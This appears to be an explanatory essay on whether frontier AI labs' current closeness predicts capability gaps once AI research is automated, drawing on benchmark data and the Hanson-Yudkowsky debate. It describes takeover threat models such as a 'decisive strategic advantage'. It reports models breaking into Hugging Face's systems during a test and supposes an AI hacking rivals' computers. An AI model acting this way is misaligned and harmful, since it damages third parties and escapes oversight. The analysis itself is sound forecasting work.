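# Whether the closeness of today's AI developers predicts the gaps after AI research is automated

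## The question, and the difference between a time lead and a capability gap

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one releases a model that can do something new, a rival usually has a comparable one within months, and the lead changes hands often. These companies are also handing more and more of their research to AI systems. If AI systems come to do all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI (automated AI research), the companies may not stay this close. Some researchers expect a lead of a few months to grow into a very large difference in what the leader's and the follower's systems can do. Others expect rivals to stay close, for much the same reasons that keep them close today.

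The question is hard because every observation of close rivals comes from a time when people did or directed most of the research. How well those observations predict the gaps after automation depends on why rivals are close now and whether automation would leave those causes in place.

### Time lead, capability gap and catch-up time

People who say that one developer is "ahead" of another may be referring to a time lead, a capability gap or a catch-up time. A time lead, called a lag from the follower's side, is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do at one moment, on some stated scale. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped improving.

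Software efficiency is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, so doubling it lets the developer reach the same performance with half the chips. If two developers are three months apart and each doubles its software efficiency every six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4. The time lead is three months, and the capability gap on this scale is 1.4-fold. A follower with 1.4 times as many chips would close that gap, because performance depends on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

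A 1.4-fold gap in effective compute is roughly a twentieth of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, equates 12 or 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute with about four such jumps. That makes about three orders of magnitude per jump, and a 1.4-fold gap is 0.15 of an order of magnitude. The conversion holds only if capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, but it suggests that three months makes little difference at that pace.

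Catch-up time can vary even when the time lead and the capability gap stay the same. Suppose the leader stops improving. A follower that doubles its efficiency every six months catches up in three months. A follower that doubles every three months, because it can copy the leader's proven methods, catches up in six weeks. A follower that doubles only once a year, because it is short of chips, takes six months.

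While AI progresses at a steady pace, a three-month lead always corresponds to the same gap in capability, so the lead in months conveys most of what matters. If automation changes the pace, the same three months correspond to a different gap.

### What it would mean to automate the work

Developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes computing power, data, algorithms and staff. The computing power comes from many thousands of specialised chips. The data include text, code and images, and increasingly material generated by other models. Algorithms are the methods that turn the data into a working model. During pretraining, the long main run, the training software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. Post-training then makes the model useful through further, shorter rounds of training. The staff devise these methods,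 test them in small experiments, write and debug the code, and decide which ideas deserve a share of the chips.

Forethought uses "software" to mean everything except the chips: training algorithms, post-training enhancements, synthetic data and better ways to use computing power when running a model. In its central example, full automation means that AI systems take over all the research and engineering work at a leading developer. Forethought expects this to happen before chip design or manufacture is automated, partly because software work is entirely virtual and partly because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them.

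The biggest change would be in who does the research. Rival developers now hire from a common pool of researchers, who read many of the same papers and sometimes change employers. After automation, a developer's research workforce would consist largely of copies of its own best model, as many as it could spare chips to run. A developer with a better model would therefore also have better researchers. The follower's own model would help it in the same way, but that model would be somewhat weaker, and both developers would still need chips for experiments.

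In the software feedback loop, better AI improves AI software, which yields still better AI without any more chips. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means such a loop compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

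Even a fully automated loop has delays. According to Forethought, training a new top model took about three months as of March 2025, so a three-month time lead is about one training run long. Fine-tuning and other post-training improvements take much less time, and a developer could complete the loop many times using those alone. The long training runs might also get shorter.

Who the rivals are also depends on which feedback loop drives progress. If better software alone is enough to speed up progress, Forethought expects power to concentrate among the owners of the AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If faster progress also needs better chips, firms and governments along the semiconductor supply chain, in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, would hold some of that power.

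### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether one project could pull far ahead. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means very rapid self-improvement. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

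Those odds concern a stranger event than the one we are considering now. Yudkowsky had in mind something like a "brain in a box in a basement", whereas today's leaders are large companies that watch one another closely. The mechanisms the two men proposed remain more relevant than the odds.

Yudkowsky's argument depended on how much of its own progress a group produces. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses and makes its own work 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by 0.5%. The rest still comes from outside at the same pace, and its rivals can use it too. A group that produces all of its own progress gets the full benefit, and can use it to make further gains. His *Total Nano Domination* (2008) extends this to a race between near-equals. In its example, several states develop computer emulations of human researchers that run at ten thousand times human speed. One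 state finds a way to make them think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. Fifty minutes at that speed is roughly a year of research, long enough to find further improvements before the others have the first.

He did not offer this as a forecast; he wrote that he did not believe in the scenario. His claim was that races become less stable as the competitors come to depend less on the outside world, even if they all start level. He also granted several conditions under which the race would stay close:

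- The competitors trade all their advances.
- Most of what each one uses still comes from the others.
- The first emulations run at a hundredth of human speed, because computers are still slow when they arrive.

He acknowledged that nanotechnology, the essay's main subject, might develop gradually, with factories making 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, so that no country would suddenly become the sole owner of a self-replicating machine. The same may well be true of automated research.

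Hanson drew on the study of innovation to list factors that widen or narrow the differences between competitors. Unequal resources widen them, as do advantages that build on earlier wins and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs narrow them. He argued that farming and industry produced much less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team's 1968 demonstration astonished other computer scientists, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate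 across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added several of his own, including recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. Most of the later disagreement is about the points raised in this exchange.

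They also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought that incompatible designs would prevent systems from using each other's improvements. Hanson expected AI to converge on common standards, as most technologies do, and he seems to have been closer to right, since the leading developers now train broadly similar neural networks. He was less accurate about what the systems would share. He was sympathetic to Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world into a database by hand, and he dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Today's models are much closer to the approach he dismissed than to Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, puts Cyc first among the predictions it treats as relatively easy to judge.

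The underlying disagreement was about evidence, and it remains unresolved. Hanson thought people should test a theory where data are plentiful before applying it to distant events. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that were testable beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. The plentiful records of close competition between AI developers are "near" data in Hanson's sense, but automated research may be the kind of case Yudkowsky had in mind.

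In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for the extreme outcome, a decisive strategic advantage, which a project has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, takes this definition as one of its starting points. Such an advantage requires much more than a large capability gap. In the comments under *Total Nano Domination*, one reader asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only nuclear power in 1945. Another thought it would have been safe from attack but had too few people, and too few ways to deliver the bombs, to go further. A leader in AI would likewise have to turn better systems into power over its rivals, which takes time and resources other than software.

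Later versions of the dispute focus less on a lone project. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts a gradual takeoff, in which ordinary political and economic competition among many actors shapes the outcome, with a sudden one that comes with little warning. Sytsma asks whether an early lead among rival economic blocs is self-limiting or self-reinforcing. He also notes an argument, which he credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, that even gradual, continuous progress could produce a decisive advantage, so a smooth takeoff does not guarantee a close race.

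### Two hypotheses, and a case between them

Under the compounding hypothesis, automation turns small time leads into large capability gaps. The leader's slightly better model does slightly better research, which produces a model that is even further ahead. The follower goes through the same process from a worse starting point. It might never fall more than three months behind and still have far less capable systems than the leader.

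Under the persistence hypothesis, gaps stay near their present size. Ideas, people, model outputs and tools keep passing from the leader to its rivals (diffusion). Limited computing power holds back the leader's experiments however many AI researchers it can run. Rivals match each advance soon after the leader shows it to be possible (fast following). If both developers in the earlier example progressed ten times as fast and the gap stayed at 1.4-fold, the time lead would have to shrink from three months to about nine days, so rivals would have to copy faster as well as invent faster.

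A gap can also fall between these two cases by being large but temporary. Suppose automated research gives the leader ten more doublings of software efficiency in two months, about a thousand-fold gain, and then reaches a ceiling. The follower starts the same climb three months after the leader did. For about a month the leader is roughly a thousand times more efficient, and over the next two months the follower catches up. The gap would look like compounding if measured at its peak and like persistence if measured at the end.

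One reader of *Total Nano Domination* raised an early form of this objection: if intelligence has an upper limit, a thirty-minute head start only means reaching it thirty minutes sooner. Another replied that the limit might be very high, and that even a fairly weak AI could use the thirty minutes to break into its rivals' computers. A leader that did so could slow or stop the follower's progress, and the gap would then last longer than thirty minutes.

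## How far apart released models are now

The examples so far assumed a three-month lead. In public data, the leader is ahead by a few weeks to well over a year, depending on the rival. These data cover only models that developers have let outsiders test.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring rules. A single benchmark can separate models only over a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near full marks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

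### How the index works

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

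The researchers estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using information about who built an AI model, when it came out or how much computing power it took. There were 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An AI model gets a score only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, since results outside that range carry little information.

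Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 arbitrarily, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. One way to interpret a difference is through the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. When the index launched, Epoch found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. By that estimate, a 2-point gap means that the leader can handle tasks about a third longer.

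To turn a capability gap into a time lead, we need the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it at about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a 2-point gap is a lead of about 1.6 months. Epoch AI also gives 14 points a year for the period since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which makes the lead about 1.7 months. Before April 2024, the frontier advanced by only about 8 points a year, and the same gap would have been a lead of three months.

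### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the top score for about a year. According to a count by the Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

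That count is of models, and counting by company gives quite a different result. Epoch AI's table lists 17 record-holders from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The record passed from one company to another nine times, and the other eight times OpenAI beat its own earlier model. The table's dates imply that OpenAI held the record for about four-fifths of the time between those two Anthropic releases, including three unbroken runs of six to seven months. Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

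On average, each new record beat the previous one by only a little over 2 points. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Larger leads could also disappear quickly. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points above Anthropic's best model in the table. That gap equals more than four months of progress at the recent pace, but Anthropic was ahead less than seven weeks later.

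At the start of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was second with 161.7. Their 90% intervals, 159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9, overlap too much to show which company was ahead. The top two were still close in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on its own composite index, six points above OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

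An undated dashboard that Globaia built on Epoch's data shows the frontier at 174 and the lead passing between laboratories 12 times. That is 11.5 points above the August record, or about nine months of progress at the usual pace. Either frontier progress sped up or part of the rise comes from Epoch refitting the scale, which can change a model's score even when its own results stay the same.

### The choice of rival

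The gap on the same index can be weeks or more than a year, depending on the rival. The table uses Epoch's scores for each company's best model as of early August 2026. It converts each model's distance from Claude Fable 5 into months at a rate of 15 points a year. It also gives how long before each rival model's release the frontier had reached the same score.

| Rival | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind at 15 points a year | Age of the matching frontier score at release |
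|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second laboratory | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | none (it set the record) |
| Moonshot, best Chinese and best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 months |
| Google DeepMind, fifth laboratory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.3 months |
| Thinking Machines, tenth laboratory | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 months |
| Mistral, best European model | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 16.3 months |

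The two ways of counting months mostly agree, except for Google. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, it was about two months behind the frontier. None of Google's later models in the table scored higher, so by August the company was more than six months behind. Any developer's lag shrinks when it releases a strong model and then grows until the next one, so a measurement on a single day can overstate or understate its usual lag.

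A better design averages the gap over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best available open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, and found the last date when the leading closed model was not statistically significantly better. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up with a past leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the runs. The average lag was four months, and the average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

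At 15 points a year, eight points is more than six months of progress, so the four-month figure looks short. The 5% rule explains much of the difference, because it counts the open model as caught up when the comparison is uncertain. When the researchers required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the old leader's, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

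The choice of index matters about as much. In *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to find when a closed model had first matched each new open one. By that measure, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. In Epoch's table, the frontier had first passed GLM-5.2's score almost seven months before its release.

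The best open-weight models now mostly come from China, but the estimated lag for Chinese models is longer than the one for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every frontier model in that time came from the United States. The open-weight lag is probably shorter partly because American companies also released strong open models in those years. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, came out in July 2024 about one point below the record.

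Kimi K3's lag of about four months is close to the smallest recorded for a Chinese model, but it is only one model. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the lags of Chinese and open models as roughly constant, even though Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. It also reports a remark by Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, that the gap may actually be widening.

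Europe is further behind. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores for the French company Mistral suggest that the lag has since grown beyond that range. Mistral's best new model was about 3.5 months behind the frontier in July 2024, about 8 months in May 2025 and about 16 months in April 2026. These are three measurements of one company, and the last two are of models that Mistral sells as "Medium", so a larger model might narrow the gap. Still, they show that a developer can drop out of the leading group while people are doing most of the research.

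### Cyber skills measured separately

A general index averages over many skills, and a rival may be much closer in one skill than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, partly to learn how long defenders have before the strongest attack skills become available to anyone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

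The range reflects two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, at four levels from technical non-expert to expert, with five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, the model must plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The network that AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck for lack of hacking skill or long-range planning.

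The most capable open models had matched closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever observed, and AISI warned that the narrower lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, and that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

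The measured lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, depended heavily on who measured it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a separate cyber index, but 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. That index draws on many tests, while Z.ai chose which tests to publicise. Open-weight models trailed by a similar margin, about seven months, on Epoch's September test of another narrow skill, following furniture assembly from photographs.

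### Errors in the measurements

Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to full marks, make the leader look closer to its rivals than it is. By the formula behind Epoch's index, a model that scores 95% on ARC-AGI is about 14 index points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 99% is about 22 points above. That 8-point difference represents more than six months of progress, while four percentage points in the middle of the scale represent less than one index point. A handful of badly written questions could therefore easily hide half a year's lead near the top of the scale.

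Top scores on several benchmarks are now at or near 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real software vulnerabilities. According to noze's commentary on the launch, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. A rival that also reached 100% on the old version could score far lower than Astra on the new one.

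Replacing old tests with harder ones can change the measured gap between the same models. OpenAI's launch figures, as noze reproduces them, included scores on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. On that version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's Astra 65.7 to 61.2, and Astra was only 0.3 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the newer version, Astra was level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

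The test harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model and manages its tools and memory, can widen or narrow the measured gap between models. If one developer's score comes from a specially adapted harness and its rival's from a standard one, most of the gap may be due to the harnesses.

*How far behind are open models* notes that poor-quality hosting may also make open-weight models look worse and inflate the gap. Testers with private questions often run these models on outside companies' servers to keep the questions from the developer. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models too, because it did not try to tune the setup to get the best out of them.

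A larger error probably works in the opposite direction, making the gap look too small. Developers can train with particular public benchmarks in mind, and Epoch cites some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's four-month estimate, the open-weight lag would be closer to eight months. That correction may be too large for Epoch's index, however, because Epoch runs some tests itself and also uses independent leaderboards.

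The single scale is also an assumption. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the data with four separate skills, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which a single axis of difficulty cannot capture. Two models with the same overall score may have different strengths. For automated AI research, the relevant gap is in coding, experiment design and research judgement, and a general score could overstate or understate it.

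### The delay between internal use and release

Public measurements start on the day a developer gives outsiders access to a model, but the developer may have been using it for months. The true lead is the measured lead plus the leader's delay in releasing its model, minus the follower's delay. If the leader waits four months and the follower releases at once, the true lead is four months longer than the measured one.

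An older case shows how much release dates can distort the gap between developers. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but released it nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025. Between those dates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index with a score of 144.6. The released o3 scored 147.1. If the December version was nearly as strong as the released one, OpenAI had the better model throughout the 16 days that Google led.

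Something similar may have happened in the spring of 2026. In April, Epoch's index put OpenAI more than four months ahead of Anthropic, but Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models whose cyber skills had impressed AISI. Epoch and METR tested the model before release, according to hugobowne's page of notes, *Epoch AI*, but it has no entry in Epoch's public table. The same notes say Anthropic has an internal version of the index that adds many of the company's private benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

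In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* describes one as the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as more capable. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the more capable model was an early version of Astra, OpenAI was using it at least six weeks before the public could. According to the same article, American companies allow only a few hundred approved organisations to use their most cyber-capable models.

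Followers hold models back as well. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, in August 2026, and by mid-October Epoch counted it as an open-weight model. This delay made Z.ai look further behind than it was. Leaders have an extra reason to wait, though. Ho points out that rivals can train on a public model's outputs, so keeping the best model private makes it harder to copy.

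Some models are missing from the index. Epoch's list for the open-weight comparison includes AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, but labels it "Unreleased" and gives it no score. Epoch says such gaps in coverage are one reason its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too small.

### What the gaps can tell a forecaster

Forecasters can use these measurements to estimate a starting lead, with wide margins. For the top two companies, zero to three months is reasonable, since the measured gap is a few weeks and differences in how long each company holds a model before release could shift that by a month or two either way. For the best Chinese or open-weight model, four to eight months fits most of the estimates, and the true gap is more likely to be near the upper end.

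The compounding and persistence hypotheses both allow for companies that are a few months apart today, so the measurements don't show how that lead will change once AI systems do the research. Eight points on the index were a year of progress before April 2024 and have been about six months since then. The index could detect a further speed-up, which would shorten that time again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, mentions the automation of AI research as a possible cause of such an acceleration. But the index would show the acceleration only once the leader let outsiders test the resulting models, and by then the company could have been using them in its own research for months.

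## How rivals matched earlier advances, and which causes would outlast automation

Past cases of catching up help explain why rivals stay close, which measurements of the gap do not. The cases have dates, and some followers have described how they did the work. In the three cases below, matching the leader took about twelve months, four months and sixteen days respectively. These figures do not show a steady acceleration, because each measures a different kind of matching.

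### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The first rival model to pass it was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic announced in March 2024 (Epoch dates it to February). In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, the programmer Willison (2024) wrote that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the more than twelve months since its release.

Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 depended on which version of GPT-4 it was compared with. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Opus scored 50.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4 scored 35.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Opus scored 86.8% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Opus was slightly behind on the American law school admission test. Most of the GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's original report, and OpenAI had improved the model since then. Opus took first place in late March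 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. A new version of GPT-4 was ahead of it by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024). So Anthropic needed a year to match the original GPT-4, and by then Opus was roughly level with OpenAI's current version.

Much of what Anthropic used was available to anyone with enough money. It trained on hardware from Amazon and Google, using free software frameworks including PyTorch (originally from Meta), JAX (from Google) and Triton (from OpenAI). The training data combined public web pages up to August 2023 with non-public data from other firms, work by paid contractors and data Anthropic generated itself. The methods included predicting the next word, learning from human feedback, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's published technique for training a model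 to follow written principles. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, so they brought some knowledge with them, though they left well before OpenAI finished GPT-4.

The August 2023 cutoff suggests that the main training run began at least five months or so after GPT-4 came out. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the year went to working out methods and how much to getting money and chips.

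### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. OpenAI showed what o1 could do but did not publish the details of its training method. In January 2025, four months after the preview and about six weeks after the full version of o1 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with similar scores on some benchmarks.

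DeepSeek had already devised GRPO, an efficient form of reinforcement learning that it then used for R1. It also seems to have needed less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that depends on an assumption about which older model OpenAI built on.

Public dates may greatly overstate how long a well-equipped rival took to copy the method behind o1. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in late February 2025, more than five months after the o1 preview. If the hearsay is right, Anthropic spent most of that time scaling up the method, testing it and turning it into a product. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time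 before announcing it, which would make its lead longer than the public dates suggest.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 23 April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts when the institute tested it before release.

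OpenAI went public sixteen days after Anthropic, too soon to have copied anything important. By late March, OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* shows that it was a fully retrained model, not an update of an existing one. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio began testing pre-release versions on 2 April, five days before Anthropic's announcement. The two companies had developed similar skills in parallel, and the gap mostly reflects when each chose to go public.

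The match was also less complete than it first appeared. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that GPT-5.5 was very close to an early internal version of Mythos Preview, but the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was much stronger. That version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The difference suggests a lead of roughly four months in cyber capabilities.

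Later tests by the institute support the same conclusion. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be very confident that the models differ. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's second network, which simulates an industrial control system.

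### How laboratories with fewer chips keep up

OpenAI and Anthropic could work in parallel because each could afford to train a frontier model. Chinese and open-weight developers have far less computing power but still trail by only months. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho's essay for Epoch AI, considers whether a laboratory can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less computing power more, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both laboratories become three times as efficient.

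Ho doubts that poorer laboratories invent faster. Scarcity does push them to economise and try unusual designs that might fail, but testing ideas also takes chips, and experiments use most of the computing budget at AI companies. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, DeepSeek pays about half as much. OpenAI and Google, which both have large supplies of chips, produced many of the most important advances, including the first reasoning models.

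Epoch AI gives an example of copying in biology. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the computing power and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

That is impressive, but it is far from enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Ho cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other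 firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. He grants that this is not directly comparable, but the effect is modest.

Distillation seems to help rivals catch up the most. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens.

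The gains from distillation shrink as the distilled model gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Some distilled models also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse elsewhere. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

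Figures from another Epoch AI dataset are broadly consistent with that guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the capabilities index in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 less than six months later. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Some of that reduction came from general software progress rather than copying. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At the central rate, it would fall about threefold in six months. Distillation, targeted benchmark training and errors in the estimates would have to explain the remaining three- or fourfold reduction.

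### What automation would do to each cause

Automation could make copying faster, because AI systems would do the copying as well as the inventing. It could also leave rivals with less to copy.

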